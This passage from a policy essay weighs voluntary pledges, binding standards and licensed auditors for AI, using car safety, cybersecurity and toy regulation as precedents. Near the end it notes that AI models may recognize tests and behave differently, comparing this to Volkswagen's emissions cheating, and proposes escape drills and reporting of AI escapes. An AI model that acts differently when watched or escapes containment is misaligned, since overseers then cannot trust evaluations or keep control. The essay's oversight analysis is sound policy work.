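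This method tends to overstate the effect of regulation, because it assumes that voluntary adoption would have stopped on the day of the proposal. AEB spread to nearly all new cars with no rule in force, so that assumption can be badly wrong. The method can also understate the effect, because carmakers may install equipment early when they expect a rule and, as Simons and colleagues note, some voluntary equipment might not have met the final standard. The standards probably saved fewer than 552,174 lives, but the estimate would have to be far too high to change the conclusion that they were worth having. The researchers put the cost of all the technologies at just over $1 trillion and the benefits at $17.3 trillion, including the value people place on staying alive and healthy. They attributed 56 percent of the costs and 63 percent of the net benefits to the standards.

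### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014 after an executive order by President Obama. Unlike the car standards, both voluntary and binding, the framework has no test that an organization can pass or fail. It groups security work under a few broad functions, such as protecting systems and detecting intruders, and leaves each organization to decide how much to do. NIST later built the AI RMF in much the same way.

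The framework was voluntary and spread widely. Gartner, a market research firm, estimated that 30 percent of American organizations were using it by 2015. But "using" could mean anything from reading it to reorganizing a security department, and the government has had trouble finding out how much organizations actually do with it. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that federal agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

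Water, one of the three, supplied some of the best evidence of an effect. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the use of recommended security controls had risen by about 32 percent among 146 water utilities that had asked for help with an assessment. But utilities that ask for help are probably more motivated than the rest, and more controls do not necessarily mean fewer break-ins. Nobody seems to have shown that the framework reduced successful attacks.

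In May 2017 President Trump ordered every federal agency to use the framework. This was the closest thing to a trial of making a general guide compulsory, and the results were poor. For fiscal 2020, inspectors general rated the security programs of only seven of 23 large civilian agencies as effective. That same year, Russian hackers got into nine federal agencies through a compromised software update from the company SolarWinds. They also broke into about 100 private companies, so the breach doesn't prove that federal agencies did worse than others. But the framework had no pass mark, so agencies could comply with the order and remain insecure.

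The Transportation Security Administration relied on voluntary guidelines for pipeline security until May 2021, when a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier to the East Coast. The agency issued binding security directives within weeks. Operators complained that the directives prescribed methods that didn't suit their equipment, and in 2022 the agency rewrote them to specify results instead. The case supports arguments both for and against binding rules. The voluntary guidelines had not prevented the shutdown, and the first directives did contain some of the bad requirements that critics of regulation predict, though the agency corrected them in about a year.

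In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity when they inspect water systems. Several states and two water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. A utility worried about a model that can complete sixty of the hundred break-in tasks therefore still relies mostly on its own voluntary measures.

### Private standards with legal force

A government can let private experts write a standard and still make it binding. NHTSA did this in its braking rule, which relies on international standards to specify the dummy cars and pedestrians used in the tests, so every laboratory tests against the same targets.

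In 2008 Congress made a private toy safety standard, ASTM F963, mandatory. When ASTM revises the standard, the new version becomes law after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) finds that it would not improve safety. This largely answers the complaint that binding standards go out of date, because ASTM can revise the text without waiting for the agency to write a new rule. A law on AI testing could work the same way, with a private body replacing water-plant tasks when they become too easy for models and an agency able to block a weaker version. That body would first have to be created, and it would have to include members other than the developers, because otherwise the companies would in effect be writing federal law.

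For many other products, the CPSC has to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own if the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to comply with it substantially. Window blinds, for example, have cords that can strangle small children, and manufacturers have had a voluntary standard for them since 1996. Children kept dying, so in 2022 the CPSC issued a rule on cords for custom-made blinds. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2023, partly because the agency had mishandled its evidence. By then, more than two decades after the first voluntary standard, manufacturers had tightened their own standard to cover most of the same hazard. The threat of a rule probably contributed to that change.

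The CPSC's two conditions are a good way to judge any voluntary standard. The braking pledge easily met the second, since every signatory reached 95 percent, but by NHTSA's reasoning it failed the first, because most deaths occur at speeds it didn't cover. The Accord can't yet meet either condition, because it has no minimum standards and its audits can stay private. No federal agency has a duty like the CPSC's for AI models, so Congress would have to create one.

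### Licensed private auditors

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed "regulatory markets." The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. Competition would reward the regulators with the best and cheapest methods.

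Two more recent proposals resemble this. In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. An early version would have let the state attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defense against some injury lawsuits. The bill stalled that year. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 would instead require the largest developers to hire federally licensed auditors.

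Competition among auditors could also favor the most lenient one, particularly under SB 813, where the certificate would have helped its holder greatly in court. Much depends on who pays the auditor and who can dismiss it.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the check | Who can dismiss the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Braking rule | Carmakers certify their own cars; NHTSA pays for its spot checks | There is no outside auditor |
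| Children's toys | The manufacturer pays a laboratory | The manufacturer can switch; the CPSC can stop accepting the laboratory's results |
| The Accord | The developer | The developer |
| SB 813, early version | Presumably the developer | The developer could switch; the state could revoke the license |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer could presumably switch; the Under Secretary could revoke the license |

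A license improves on the Accord because an auditor that approves anything risks losing its whole business. But regulators rarely revoke licenses, while the auditor's client decides every year whether to renew its contract.

An experiment in India suggests that this matters a great deal. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year it also paid them more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.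 Because the regulator combined these changes, the experiment doesn't show which had the largest effect.

Congress could copy most of this. Developers would pay a fee to the Commerce Department, which would assign each of them a licensed auditor and check a sample of the results. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in AP's November report what role government testing plays if companies are also hiring their own evaluators. Under this system, CAISI would have the clear and valuable job of repeating some of the private auditors' tests, which it could do with a fairly small staff.

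Developers could reasonably object that an assigned auditor might need access to unreleased models worth billions of dollars, and that few firms can both protect those models and test them well. Random assignment also wouldn't mean much with only three or four qualified auditors. This is a reason to start with a short list and let a developer reject an auditor for a stated conflict of interest, but it doesn't justify letting the developer choose the auditor.

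### How much of this applies to AI?

The worst AI risks are harder to test for and measure than car crashes. The physics of a crash at 25 mph was the same in 2016 as in 2026, and crashes are so common that researchers could check millions of them to find out whether the technology that passed the test saved people on the road. AI models change every few months, and a serious attack on a water system might happen once or never. Nobody can calculate a figure like IIHS's 42,000 crashes for AI, because there is no reliable count of incidents to start from.

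The long lead times in car safety standards don't suit AI either. Giving carmakers five years to redesign their vehicles is defensible, but a five-year deadline for AI safeguards would apply to models that nobody can describe today.

AI models that recognize when they are being tested have a precedent in cars. Volkswagen programmed about half a million diesel cars sold in the United States to detect an official emissions test and run cleanly until it ended. A binding standard and a powerful regulator didn't prevent this. University researchers exposed it by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment in the back. Regulators could then punish the company, which cost it billions of dollars. The equivalent of the road test for AI is monitoring models in real use, which outsiders can't do much of without the developers' cooperation. A model might also behave differently in tests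 without anyone having programmed it to, which would make it harder to assign blame.

Cybersecurity resembles AI more closely, because in both fields attackers adapt and there is no agreed way to measure safety. Its record is a reason not to make the AI RMF compulsory as it stands, since the AI RMF has no pass mark either.

The braking pledge did better because outsiders could check it. It had a numerical target, a deadline, a named list of companies and a public report every year. An AI pledge could have the same features even while the science is unsettled. For example, each developer could promise to run a monthly escape drill on its test network and publish how long its staff took to notice the escape. The results wouldn't prove the developer could contain a very capable model, but a company whose staff took two days would have a strong reason to improve before the next report.

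An AI pledge would also share the pledge's weaknesses. Companies will tend to agree to a standard they already expect to meet, and officials may then treat the agreement as a reason to delay a rule. An AI pledge is therefore safer if the law sets a date after which an agency must decide whether the pledge is good enough.

Some duties don't depend on a settled test. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, although it had no standard for how well those systems should drive and did not yet know what a good one would look like. A similar duty for AI developers to report break-ins and escapes would help the victims immediately and begin producing the incident data needed to write a good standard.
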